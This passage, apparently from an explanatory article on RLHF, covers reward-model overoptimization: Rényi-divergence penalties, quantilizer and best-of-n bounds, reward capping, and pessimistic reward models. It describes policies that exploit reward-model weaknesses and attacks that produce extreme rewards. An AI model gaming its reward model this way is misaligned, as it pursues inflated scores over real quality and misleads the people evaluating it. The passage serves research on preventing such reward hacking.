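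Light tails do not make the reward models safe, however, because light-tailed noise alone does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value, because answers that exploit a reward model may have features that people dislike. If so, the training has the same kind of problem as Neth's planner, and measuring the tails will not reveal it.

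#### Stronger penalties and more cautious scores

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α. For α above 1 it is:

**log(the average of (π(y)/π₀(y))^α under the original model) / (α − 1)**

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio of any answer's new probability to its old one. A quantilizer limits that ratio to 1/q. Best-of-n sampling limits it to n, because an answer must be among the n samples to be chosen, so it has the same kind of cost guarantee.

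Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise, provided the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−tᶿ) for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails but not power laws. Because the result limits only the reward, it prevents extreme inflation of the score but doesn't ensure that the true value improves.

Experiments on a small Qwen language model compared the KL penalty with higher-order Rényi penalties. Common reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the first set of tests made the tails heavier by raising each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results. With the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as training moved the language model further from its starting point.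 Higher-order Rényi penalties kept the two reward models in closer agreement, both in these tests and in a second set where the extreme rewards came from attacks on the reward model's weaknesses.

Raising rewards to a power does not change their order, so best-of-n sampling would have picked the same answers. The collapse came from training that responds to the size of a reward as well as its rank. A designer who trusts only the ranking can avoid this problem by capping the rewards, but Kwa and colleagues warn against this where size matters. A stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

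*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) changes the reward model instead of the penalty, retraining it to be pessimistic so that it no longer overrates answers unlike those in its training data. A KL penalty greatly improved the language model trained with the ordinary reward model, but the one trained with the pessimistic reward model did better without any penalty.
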